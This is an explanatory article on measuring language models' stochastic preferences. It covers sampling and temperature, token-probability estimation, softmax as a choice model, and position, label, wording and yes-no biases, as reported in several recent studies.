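# Measuring the Stochastic Preferences of Language Models from Few Prompts

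## What is a stochastic preference in a language model?

A stochastic preference is a tendency to choose one option over another with some probability, rather than always or never. Psychologists and economists developed the idea for people, who often choose differently when offered the same two options again. Researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can also give different answers to the same question. People already use these models to simulate survey respondents, assist with peer review and answer ethical questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) treats a model's choices as evidence of what it prefers, values or would recommend.

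The basic instrument for measuring a model's preferences is the forced choice, a prompt that requires the model to pick exactly one of two or more options. Suppose a researcher shows a model a joke about a dentist, labelled "A", and a joke about a parrot, labelled "B", and asks which is funnier, allowing only a letter as the answer. The researcher sends this prompt ten times and gets "A" seven times. Each answer is a sample, and the proportion of "A" answers is 0.7.

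Strictly, it describes only those ten answers. The researcher wants to know the choice probability, which is how often the model would pick an option if the same prompt were run indefinitely under fixed settings. The two can differ a good deal. A model that picks "A" with a probability of exactly 0.5 returns seven or more "A"s in ten samples about 17% of the time. Even a perfectly measured 0.7 would apply only to the letter "A" in this prompt, with this wording and the dentist joke listed first, so we cannot tell from one prompt whether the model prefers the joke itself.

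### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. When the whole reply is a single letter, one draw determines the answer. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3, about seven runs in ten will produce "A".

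Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The letter they choose then depends on the reasoning they happened to write, so the choice probability is an average over all the reasoning they might have written.

Temperature is the setting that controls how evenly the program draws the next token from the model's probabilities. At 1.0 the program uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one, so the model in the example would answer "A" in every run. The split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes roughly 0.84 to 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and roughly 0.60 to 0.40 at 2.0. The definition of a choice probability has to include the words "under fixed settings" because the probability changes with temperature even when the jokes and the model stay the same.

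Studies differ in the temperature they use. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted scores to 23 models' choices among 500 possible events, and for most of their experiments sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Chawla and colleagues used the default temperature in each model's configuration, which may differ between models. Temperature may affect a ranking less than it affects a single rate. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, the options' average scores correlated above 0.99 between settings.

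### Three sources of variation

The variation described so far comes from random sampling under one prompt, and repeating the prompt averages it out. A thousand runs of the joke prompt would estimate its choice probability to within about three percentage points.

Differences between prompt variants are a separate issue. A prompt variant is a version of a question with the same intended meaning but different wording, labels or option order, and each variant has its own choice probability. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings in their joke task. Two cast the model as a professional comedian, and each wording told the model either to select the funnier joke or to determine which joke was funnier. They showed every pair in both orders under every wording, making eight conditions per pair, and drew the labels at random from the alphabet.

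Averaging over such conditions can hide large differences between them. Suppose a model chooses the dentist joke with probability 0.95 under two wordings of the prompt and 0.45 under two others. The average is 0.7, the same as if the probability were 0.7 under all four. But none of these wordings has a probability of 0.7, and which joke the model chooses more often depends on the wording. More samples from the same four prompts would only confirm these differences.

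A third possibility is that the choices shift between several underlying rankings. The model might sometimes choose as if it ranked jokes by wordplay and sometimes as if it ranked them by absurdity, with each ranking internally consistent. This source is more conjectural than the other two because researchers see only the choices and must infer the rankings. Chawla and colleagues argue for it because a description with several rankings often predicted withheld comparisons better than a description with one, across seven models with public weights. They concede that the inferred rankings lack independent validation.

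### Three explanations of a 50% choice rate

The sources of variation are easiest to confuse when a model picks each option half the time. Suppose the researcher now sends the joke question twenty times, with the dentist joke first in ten of the prompts and second in the other ten, and shuffles the prompts. The model picks the dentist joke ten times. At least three explanations could account for that result.

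| Explanation | Dentist joke wins when first | Dentist joke wins when second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between the jokes | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Habit of picking the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Two opposed rankings, each used half the time | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The habit is an extreme position effect, a change in the choice caused by where an option appears in the prompt. The total doesn't show it, because random order spreads it evenly over both jokes, but the researcher can see it by counting the two orders separately.

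Mazeika and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o in which the habit of answering "A" seems to reflect indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, the model answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They interpret "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. In a wider comparison that supports this reading, scores fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices better than scores fitted without the averaging. That is a good reason to record such pairs as 50–50, but weaker evidence that the model has anything like a settled attitude of indifference, since a position habit that only strong differences can override would produce the same pattern.

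Indifference and opposed rankings are harder to tell apart because their rows in the table are identical and would stay identical after a million samples. Statisticians call this an identification problem, since even unlimited data on this one pair of jokes could not single out one of the two explanations. The researcher would need other evidence, such as how often each joke is chosen over other jokes, or whether the model favors one ranking under one wording and the opposite ranking under another.

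The difference matters to users because each normally sees one sampled answer, not the average. If the model is indifferent, neither answer reflects a preference. But if it alternates between two opposed rankings, two users can get advice based on opposite priorities, and no one can detect this from the 50% rate alone.

### How human choice research became probabilistic

Researchers studying human choice met these difficulties long before language models existed. In experiments, people asked repeatedly about the same pair of options often changed their answers without any sign that their tastes had changed. This did not fit the classical theory, which assumed that a person has a fixed preference for one of the two options or is indifferent between them.

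In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone built this inconsistency into the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer who compares two handwriting specimens several times will not always judge the same one better. Thurstone concluded that the observer's inner response to each specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen produces the higher response at that moment. The observer's answer changes more often when the specimens are closer in quality, so a researcher can estimate the distance between them from how often each is chosen.

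Economists took up probabilistic choice in the 1950s. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of the period, traces their attempts through Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, Jacob Marschak and Richard Quandt. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule relating choice probabilities on different menus. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, the ratio should remain two to one when the restaurant adds a sandwich. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, call the starting point of the field's theoretical development. Such a rule is attractive when observations are few, because a few measured ratios can be used to predict choices on many untested menus. But the economist Gérard Debreu questioned as early as 1960 whether people obey it, and much of the later literature grew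 out of alternatives to it.

Also in 1960, Block and Marschak examined a different account, in which a person has a set of complete rankings of the options. For each choice, the person draws one ranking at random and takes the highest-ranked option available. Each choice is consistent with the ranking drawn, so any inconsistency between choices comes entirely from the random draw.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) defined preference in a way that allows for inconsistent choices: a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Occasional reversals are then compatible with a preference. The interesting failures are cycles, in which a person usually chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Tversky reported such cycles for most of the eight students he had selected as likely to show them. His interpretation is still disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober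 re-examined the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference.

### One noisy score or many rankings

Two of these ideas recur throughout the work on language models. Thurstone's leads to the independent-noise model, in which each option has one fixed score and independent random noise is added at each choice. The model is like a single flower-show judge whose eye is a little unsteady. Each rose has one true standing with this judge, who makes mistakes mainly between roses of similar quality. Economists use a closely related model that splits an option's value into a systematic part and an error. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies it to language models that shop on a user's behalf.

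Block and Marschak model stochastic preference as a mixture of rankings, in which a complete ranking is drawn at random for each choice. In the flower show, this means that the judges are consistent but have different tastes, and one is picked at random to judge each pair. Two roses can each win half the time even though every judge strongly prefers one to the other, because half the judges prefer the first rose and half prefer the second.

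If the unsteady judge forms a fresh noisy impression of every rose before each decision, those impressions rank all the roses, so the independent-noise model is itself a restricted kind of mixture of rankings. Researchers can still dispute whether a language model's choices fit that restriction. "Random utility model" is the general name for a mixture of rankings, but Chawla and colleagues use it only for the independent-noise family, which they reject as an account of their data.

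### What "preference" claims about the model

In most of this work, saying that a model has preferences means that its behaviour can be explained as if preference orderings had generated it. Chawla and colleagues state this in a footnote and add that they imply nothing about the mechanism. Nor does the word "preference" imply that the model feels anything. Thurstone was similarly careful when writing about people. He said readers might call the inner process "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical" as they pleased, because his law did not depend on the answer. Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing from the coherence of the choices and from representations inside the network that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The measurements of choice probability are the same on either view.

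A model that replies with a single letter draws a ranking only in a figurative sense. The network performs the same computation each time it receives the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, so it does not switch between rankings from run to run. Chance enters only when the program samples the letter. The case is less clear for a model that reasons before it answers. Its opening sentences are also sampled and can commit the rest of the text to one line of argument, which may be something close to drawing a ranking.

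The word "preference" also covers more than liking. In two of their four tasks, Chawla and colleagues asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. A model that "prefers" Denver in the first task is only naming it as the larger city. In another task, taken from the Moral Machine survey of self-driving car dilemmas, the model had to choose which person the car should sacrifice, so the option it chose most often was the person it protected least.

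### What "limited prompts" can mean

A study can have too few samples, wordings, pairs of options or task types (called elicitation formats), and each shortage leaves something different unknown. With few samples, the choice probability for a given prompt remains uncertain. With few wordings, a researcher cannot tell whether the model is responding to the question or to its phrasing. With few pairs, the researcher has to infer how some options compare. With few elicitation formats, the researcher cannot tell whether a choice between "A" and "B" has any bearing on how the same model would respond when asked for a rating, a price or free text.

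More runs of the same prompt do not make up for a lack of different wordings. With ten thousand runs of the joke prompt, we could estimate its choice probability to within a percentage point, but we would not have tried any other wording.

Researchers have to choose what to test because covering everything would take too many prompts. Fifty jokes form 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair under eight conditions takes 9,800 different prompts before any are repeated. Chawla and colleagues still tested every pair in each task. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 events, which form 124,750 pairs, and sampling each pair ten times in each of two orders would take about 2.5 million answers per model. They therefore compared only some of the pairs, using the answers already collected to pick the next pairs likely to be most informative. Both studies covered many subjects but relied mainly on one elicitation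 format, a forced choice between two options.

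## How is a choice probability measured?

Researchers can estimate the choice probability for a given prompt by running the prompt many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answer tokens. Reading the probabilities often takes far fewer runs, but it works only if the company serving the model reveals them and the researcher can find the point in the reply that determines the answer.

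### Counting answers and reading token probabilities

Counting requires only the model's replies, and more runs make the estimate more precise. When the true probability is 0.7, the standard error (the typical gap between estimate and truth) is about 0.14 after ten runs and 0.05 after a hundred. Rare answers are harder to measure because they may not appear at all. An option with a probability of 0.05 is absent from ten runs about 60% of the time, and then it looks the same as an option the model never picks.

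To read the probabilities, the researcher looks one step earlier. Before the sampling program draws a token, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. At a temperature of 1, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 means "A" scores 0.85 higher than "B". At a temperature of 0.5, the same difference is doubled, so the split widens to 0.84 to 0.16.

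The model always gives some probability to tokens outside the menu. Suppose it gives "A" 0.56, "B" 0.24 and everything else 0.20. Dividing the first two figures by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.7 and 0.3. This normalisation over the allowed answers has the same effect as discarding every run that returns anything else. One letter can correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities before normalising.

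Many sampling programs also drop unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If "A" has a probability of 0.92 and "B" 0.08, a program with a threshold of 0.9 never draws "B". Someone who sampled a thousand answers might then conclude that the model always picks "A", but could still see the 8% for "B" in the untruncated token probabilities.

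Counting answers and reading probabilities therefore give the same result without conversion only when the program samples from the full distribution at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the share of "A" among repeated one-letter answers approaches 0.84, while an interface that reports the original probabilities still shows 0.7. Both figures are correct for their own temperature, and the softmax formula converts one into the other. This conversion doesn't work for longer replies, because temperature also changes the words that lead up to the answer.

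### Finding the answer in a longer reply

When a model answers in a sentence, the first word does not settle which option it chooses. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) therefore locate the pivot token, the first token that does. If a prompt offers a shopper Pampers, Huggies or neither, and the model replies "I would choose Pampers", the pivot is the first token of the brand name. They take the probabilities at that position, normalise them over the available options, and call the result "model belief", a term that refers only to these next-token probabilities.

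The pivot comes at different positions in different runs, after different words, so it is not obvious that averaging these beliefs gives the choice probability. The proof holds the words before the pivot fixed. Given those words, the program draws the pivot from the model's own probabilities, so the chance that this run selects option j equals the run's belief in j, written b(j). Averaging over all the openings that the model might write, each weighted by its frequency, then gives

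E[b(j)] = E[P(choice = j | opening)] = P(choice = j)

The first equality depends on what Sun and Zhang call unbiased sampling, meaning a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

The two methods have the same average but differ in how much they vary from run to run. For any one option,

variance of the choice = variance of b + E[b(1 − b)]

The last term is the noise from the final draw. Averaging beliefs leaves out this noise, which counting includes, so it is never noisier than counting. How much noise it removes depends on how much of the choice is already determined before the model reaches the pivot. In all three cases below, the choice probability for "A" is 0.7.

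| Belief in "A" | Choice variance | Belief variance | Effect on the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in every run | 0.21 | 0 | One reading is enough |
| 0.9 in 75% of runs, 0.1 in the rest | 0.21 | 0.12 | Counting needs 1.75 times as many |
| 1 in 70% of runs, 0 in the rest | 0.21 | 0.21 | No saving |

A bare one-letter reply corresponds to the first row. Reading the probabilities once gives exactly 0.7, whereas counting replies takes 84 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.05. In the last row, the model reasons before it answers, and its reasoning has already settled the letter by the time it reaches the pivot. The probabilities there give no more information than the letter itself, so the researcher needs as many runs as counting does.

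Sun and Zhang compared the variance of choices and beliefs by having OpenAI's GPT-4o act as a shopper. They fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents per diaper, varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, and ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. The average variance at a given price was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, a ratio of 24.

They then fitted a standard demand model and estimated how strongly price affected the choice. To come within 10% of the full-data estimate in 95% of trials, they needed 5 runs per price with beliefs and 93 with counted choices. To come within 5%, they needed 16 and 383. With only one run per price, the average price coefficient was −0.468 from beliefs, close to the full-data value of −0.463, and −8.754 from choices. One answer per price can make demand look like an abrupt switch between brands, which pushes the fitted coefficient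 towards extreme values. At 100 runs per price, the two methods gave almost the same coefficient on average, but the estimates from counted choices still varied about four times as much from trial to trial. By then, counted choices did better only at predicting choices at prices left out of the fitting, and only very slightly.

The roughly 20-fold saving depended heavily on how GPT-4o replied. The ten most common openings, which covered about 95% of the replies, all named a brand before giving any reason. That is close to the first row of the table, and the saving would have been smaller with a model that weighed the brands first. The benchmark was GPT-4o's own behaviour over 1,000 runs of a single wording. The study shows how to recover that behaviour from few prompts, but leaves open whether real shoppers, or the same model given another wording, would respond to prices in the same way.

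### Softmax as a theory of choice

The softmax formula has a second life in economics, where Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s to model decisions by consumers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, make the connection explicit. They write the appeal of each token as its score plus random noise,

Uᵢ = uᵢ + T εᵢ

and suppose that the model outputs whichever token has the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random values, the resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax.

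Token i is chosen when the noise on every other token j is below (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T + εᵢ. A Gumbel term is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The terms are independent, so for a given εᵢ, the probability that token i is chosen is the product of these expressions, whose exponents add. Averaging over the possible values of εᵢ gives 1/Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T), which is the softmax formula rearranged.

This is an independent-noise model in which the researcher can see the scores and set the amount of noise, whereas economists studying people have to infer both from choices. Game theorists call the same rule quantal response, and *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) treats temperature as the language model's counterpart of the rule's rationality parameter. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the better option, and it errs more often as the temperature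 rises.

The identity holds for any prompt, including one that asks for a random letter, because the logarithms of any list of positive probabilities are scores that reproduce the list exactly. A good fit to one prompt is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the model has a preference or a utility function.

A stable utility has to carry over from one prompt to another. Suppose the dentist joke wins with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Softmax can fit both prompts exactly by putting the dentist joke 2.94 points ahead in the first and 0.41 behind in the second, but no single score for the joke's funniness fits both. Buchanan and Foster accept this point and treat the usual requirements of rational choice as properties to test across prompts.

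### Twelve models choosing investments

In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the options were investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns might vary. The prompt asked for only "A" or "B" and ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token should be the answer. They tested twelve models, all of which answered without reasoning first in the main experiment. For the seven with public weights, they read the scores directly. For the five proprietary models, they mostly repeated each prompt 20 to 50 times, although Google's interface supplied first-token probabilities for most of the tests. They kept the temperature at 1 and switched off truncation.

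They also showed each menu in both orders. If the first label carries a constant bonus, it adds the same amount to both score gaps, while the preference for the portfolio changes sign. Taking half the difference between the gaps therefore removes the bonus and leaves the preference. Most of the tests use these corrected gaps.

Six diagnostics measure whether the choices behave as a utility would require. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and averages over many menus.

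| Diagnostic | Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability falls on the menu's letters | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | Higher return with lower risk wins | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual path from a worse to a better portfolio crosses a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
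| Transitivity | Rankings from separate pairs fit together | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

(The paper's prose puts the lowest transitivity score at 0.957, which does not match its own table of results.)

The models did perfectly on monotonicity and continuity, but these tests are easy to pass. A model passes the first if it favors higher return and lower risk, however weakly. The failures were on tests that changed an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Even the best reflexivity score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between two identical portfolios, and a score near zero means that the model almost always gives the same letter. On the last diagnostic, a score of 0.5 for a single menu means that adding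 a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Four of the twelve models averaged well below 0.5.

The order in which two different portfolios are listed can change which one a model chooses. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster count how often the seven public-weight models chose the same letter after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where extra return came with extra risk, and in 42% where the fitted utilities were equal. Similarly, when GPT-4o chose between money and a car, a large enough difference overcame its tendency to answer "A". Buchanan and Foster argue that the reflexivity failures don't harm an investor, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. But when an investor asks for advice on a close decision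 between different portfolios, their order could affect the answer.

### How cautious are the models?

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A positive β means that the model is averse to risk. They regressed the score gap between two portfolios on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ², and obtained β from the ratio of the two coefficients. For the proprietary models they fitted the equivalent equation to the sampled answers. Temperature rescales both coefficients equally and so drops out of β. The overall strength of preference is another matter: from sampled answers alone, a researcher who does not know the temperature cannot separate a weak preference from a high temperature.

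All twelve estimates of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. This range is wide enough to change the advice a model would give. For example, a safer portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% has the same utility as a riskier one with 14% and 35% when β is about 0.0053. The formula therefore ranks the riskier portfolio higher for Qwen and the safer one higher for Ministral.

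Changing the wording of the prompt affected the estimates about as much as changing the model. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the conversational prompt with a compact one, Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which is in the middle of the models' estimates. A third wording also gave 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is barely distinguishable from indifference to risk, while Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 throughout. Redrawing the menus at random, with the original wording, moved the estimates by at most about 12%. There is therefore good support for the claim that the models are risk averse on this kind of question, but not for ranking them by caution from one wording.

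They also tested whether their method could recover a known utility. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045 respectively, and penalised position effects during training. On new menus the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, and reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both copies. They report that each target lies inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval, but by their own standard errors both targets are more than three standard errors from the estimates. The estimates are still close enough to show that the procedure works when a stable utility exists, though not that the untrained models had one.

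### Hidden probabilities and answers outside the menu

Access to token probabilities varies between companies and perhaps over time. Buchanan and Foster report that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's interface exposed them, but the year before, Sun and Zhang had read them from a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface. Researchers therefore have to check the exact model version and interface they plan to use, and a study that depends on the probabilities may be impossible to repeat later. Access can also be partial. OpenAI returned at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so an option outside that list would appear to have zero probability. Sun and Zhang found that a few tokens usually held most of the probability, so this limit matters less for common answers than for rare ones.

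Answers outside the menu are a separate problem, because normalisation hides them. Llama 3.1 70B placed about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters, even when its reply was prefilled with "I choose Option". A normalised figure for that model describes only the remaining three quarters. Some of the excluded tokens may be refusals or formatting marks, while others may begin a valid answer in words.

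If so, the first token and the full reply can give different results. The model above gives "A" 0.56 and "B" 0.24 as its first token. Suppose the other 0.20 all goes to "The". Normalising over the two letters gives "A" a probability of 0.7. But if every reply beginning with "The" recommends the joke labelled "B", the model chooses "A" in only 56% of full replies and "B" in 44%. Measuring the first-token probabilities more precisely would not correct this difference.

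In the diaper replies, GPT-4o reached its pivot at about the sixth token on average, and its most common openings began with "I" or "Based", so the first token gave almost no information about its choice of brand. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by writing the start of the answer themselves, so that the model's first token is its whole answer. But they then measure the model's choice after an opening it might not have written, and it may choose differently when users let it reply freely. A researcher has to compare the model's answers under both methods to find out whether it does.

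### Reasoning and temperature

Models that reason before answering are harder to measure by reading probabilities. Sun and Zhang point out that the interfaces to models such as OpenAI's o3 may return only the final output, not the reasoning. Even when the reasoning is visible, the model can mention each option several times before choosing one, which makes the pivot hard to locate. Asking the model to decide first and explain afterwards solves that problem, but it removes reasoning that might have changed the decision. The dependable method for these models is to let them finish and count the answers, which takes many runs.

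Reasoning can also change the preference under study. Buchanan and Foster asked four of their public-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated β fell by nearly half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. Position effects mostly grew. For Llama, the bonus for the first label rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the score scale. Between two equally good portfolios, this raises the odds of choosing the first label from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. These are small models instructed to reason, and dedicated reasoning models may behave differently. Even so, a one-token measurement should not be treated as a stand-in for what the same model would choose after deliberation.

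Temperature has further effects when a reply is several words long. Sun and Zhang varied it from 0 to 1.8 with Pampers priced at 31 cents. Below 1, the counted choices overstated the share of the more popular brand, as the softmax formula predicts, while the average belief stayed close to its value at a temperature of 1. Above 1, both measures moved towards an even split because the program drew less likely openings, which changed the probabilities at the pivot. Even at 0, belief varied a little between runs of the same prompt.

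It is less clear whether temperature affects different models differently. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tasks, sorting insurance claims and choosing between gambles, at five temperatures each. He collected about 300 choices per temperature and estimated how closely they followed the option with the highest expected utility, where 0 means random choice and higher numbers mean closer agreement. For GPT-4o, the estimate on the gambles fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5, and it also declined on the insurance task. The estimate was finite even at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness, because the statistical model treats any departure from the fitted utility as noise.

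Claude's estimates rose and fell without a clear trend, but this may not reflect a difference between the two models. Helzner calculated that his insurance experiment could reliably detect a decline in Claude only if it exceeded about 36 points per unit of temperature. GPT-4o's decline on that task was about 25, so the experiment could have missed an equally large decline in Claude. The temperature ranges were also unequal, because Anthropic's interface stopped at 1.0. In both tasks, the models wrote an assessment of each option before choosing. Temperature affected that text too, so GPT-4o's decline may come from the assessments, the choices or both.

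## What do wording and option order do to a measured choice?

Changing the order of the options, the letters or numbers that label them, or the wording of the question can reverse a model's usual choice, even when the options stay the same. These are called position, label and wording effects. In yes-or-no questions, a model can also favour one answer regardless of what is asked. Every prompt has some order, labels and wording, so a choice probability from a single prompt mixes these effects with the model's preference.

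### Position or label?

In the joke question, the dentist joke comes first and is labeled "A". Swapping the jokes makes the parrot joke both first and "A", so if the model keeps picking the first option, either the position or the letter could be responsible. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to move the labels separately, for example by printing option "B" above option "A".

Studies disagree about whether an option's label or its position affects a model's choice more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which the label outweighed the position, and another in which 43 models favoured "A" even after the researchers randomised the order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) suggests that position matters more in long menus. Given 160 candidates, most models favoured those near the front of the list, even when the researchers reversed the index numbers. If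 the models had been drawn to low numbers, the reversal should have moved their choices to the back. Both effects may be real and depend on the model and the menu, so a study of a new model needs to test for each.

With two options, a researcher can show both orders. Ten options have more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers use a Latin square, a small set of orders in which each option appears equally often in each position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) did this for 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers reflecting the values of different cultural regions. Over 36,977 choices by 17 models, the association between position and choice was between 0.05 and 0.09 for each region's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. *CCD-Bench* credits the Latin square for these low figures, but a Latin square only spreads a position effect evenly over the options and doesn't make a model less sensitive to position. The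 figures also pool all 17 models, so a tendency to choose early options in some models could cancel a tendency to choose late ones in others.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent choices

A position effect does little harm if it only breaks ties. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested whether it can also override a preference. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B pick the better of two wall colours for a child's room and the stronger of two résumés. The colours and the résumés each came in four tiers of quality, and they deliberately paired options that were close in quality. They showed each colour pair 50 times in each order at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and ran 768 résumé comparisons per model at each temperature.

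They classify each pair by comparing the results at two temperatures:

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for x | x wins in both orders | x wins more than half the time overall |
| Fragile preference for x | The same position wins in both orders | x wins more than half the time overall |
| Indifference | The same position wins in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

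Sampling at a temperature of 1 with the options in both orders can reveal small preferences that position effects hide at a temperature of 0. In an example from the paper, x has a utility of 5.0, y has 5.1, and the first position adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always chooses whichever option comes first. If a temperature of 1 adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the model chooses y 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Across both orders, it chooses y 62.5% of the time, which shows the preference for y.

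In all twelve combinations of model and tier tested on colours, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0, so every pair looked like a tie. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so position had been overriding a preference in those eight. The other four may also have a preference that the test missed. With 100 answers per pair, an option needs about 61 wins to pass a simple significance test, so a true rate of 55% would usually go undetected.

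The direction of the order effect depended on quality. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the two better tiers and the second in the two worse ones. The other models also switched from first to second as quality fell, but at different points. With three colours, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one in the third tier at temperature 0. No single correction for "first-option bias" would work in all these cases.

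The effect of position was large compared with that of gender, a bias auditors already look for. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position in 93.6% of comparisons between candidates of the same gender, and in 92.8% of those between a man and a woman. But Yin and colleagues selected pairs of candidates who were nearly tied, so their results show that position can decide between similar candidates but don't show how often it would in an ordinary pool of applicants.

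### Yes-or-no questions

A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". Some models answer "no" to both. They may be biased toward the word "no", toward the position where it appears, or toward denying whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using twenty moral dilemmas, each with one course of action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. He ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

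Huang's basic measure is how often the model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" means endorsing it, minus how often it does so when "no" means endorsing it. A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always says "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first and, by calculation, −0.49 when "no" was printed first. The average of these scores, −0.70, measures the pull towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures the pull towards the answer printed last. Huang could decode fewer of this model's answers than he had planned, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effects.

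This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from affirming the question. Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varied which label meant affirming and which came first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had scored −0.08 on the original yes-or-no measure. With neutral labels, its pull towards affirming was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, and it persisted with several other pairs of labels. An audit that only reversed the questions and the printed order would have rated this model among the best. Perhaps a pull towards the word "no" was cancelling the pull towards affirming, although the two figures come from different formats, so the effects may not be additive.

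To explain why the bias is larger for some dilemmas than others, Huang fitted the formula

P = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

P is the probability of endorsing the rule-breaking course. θ is the model's underlying stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1. Huang estimated it from separate numerical ratings. The offset m is how far the question's form shifts this stance, with a plus sign in one form and a minus sign in the other. The parameter s sets how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. When s is small, the model switches answers abruptly near a tie.

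Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. For a dilemma where θ is 0.2, the two forms give probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38, so the form of the question determines which course the model usually chooses. When θ is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.95. The offset is the same, but it has little effect because the model's stance is far from a tie.

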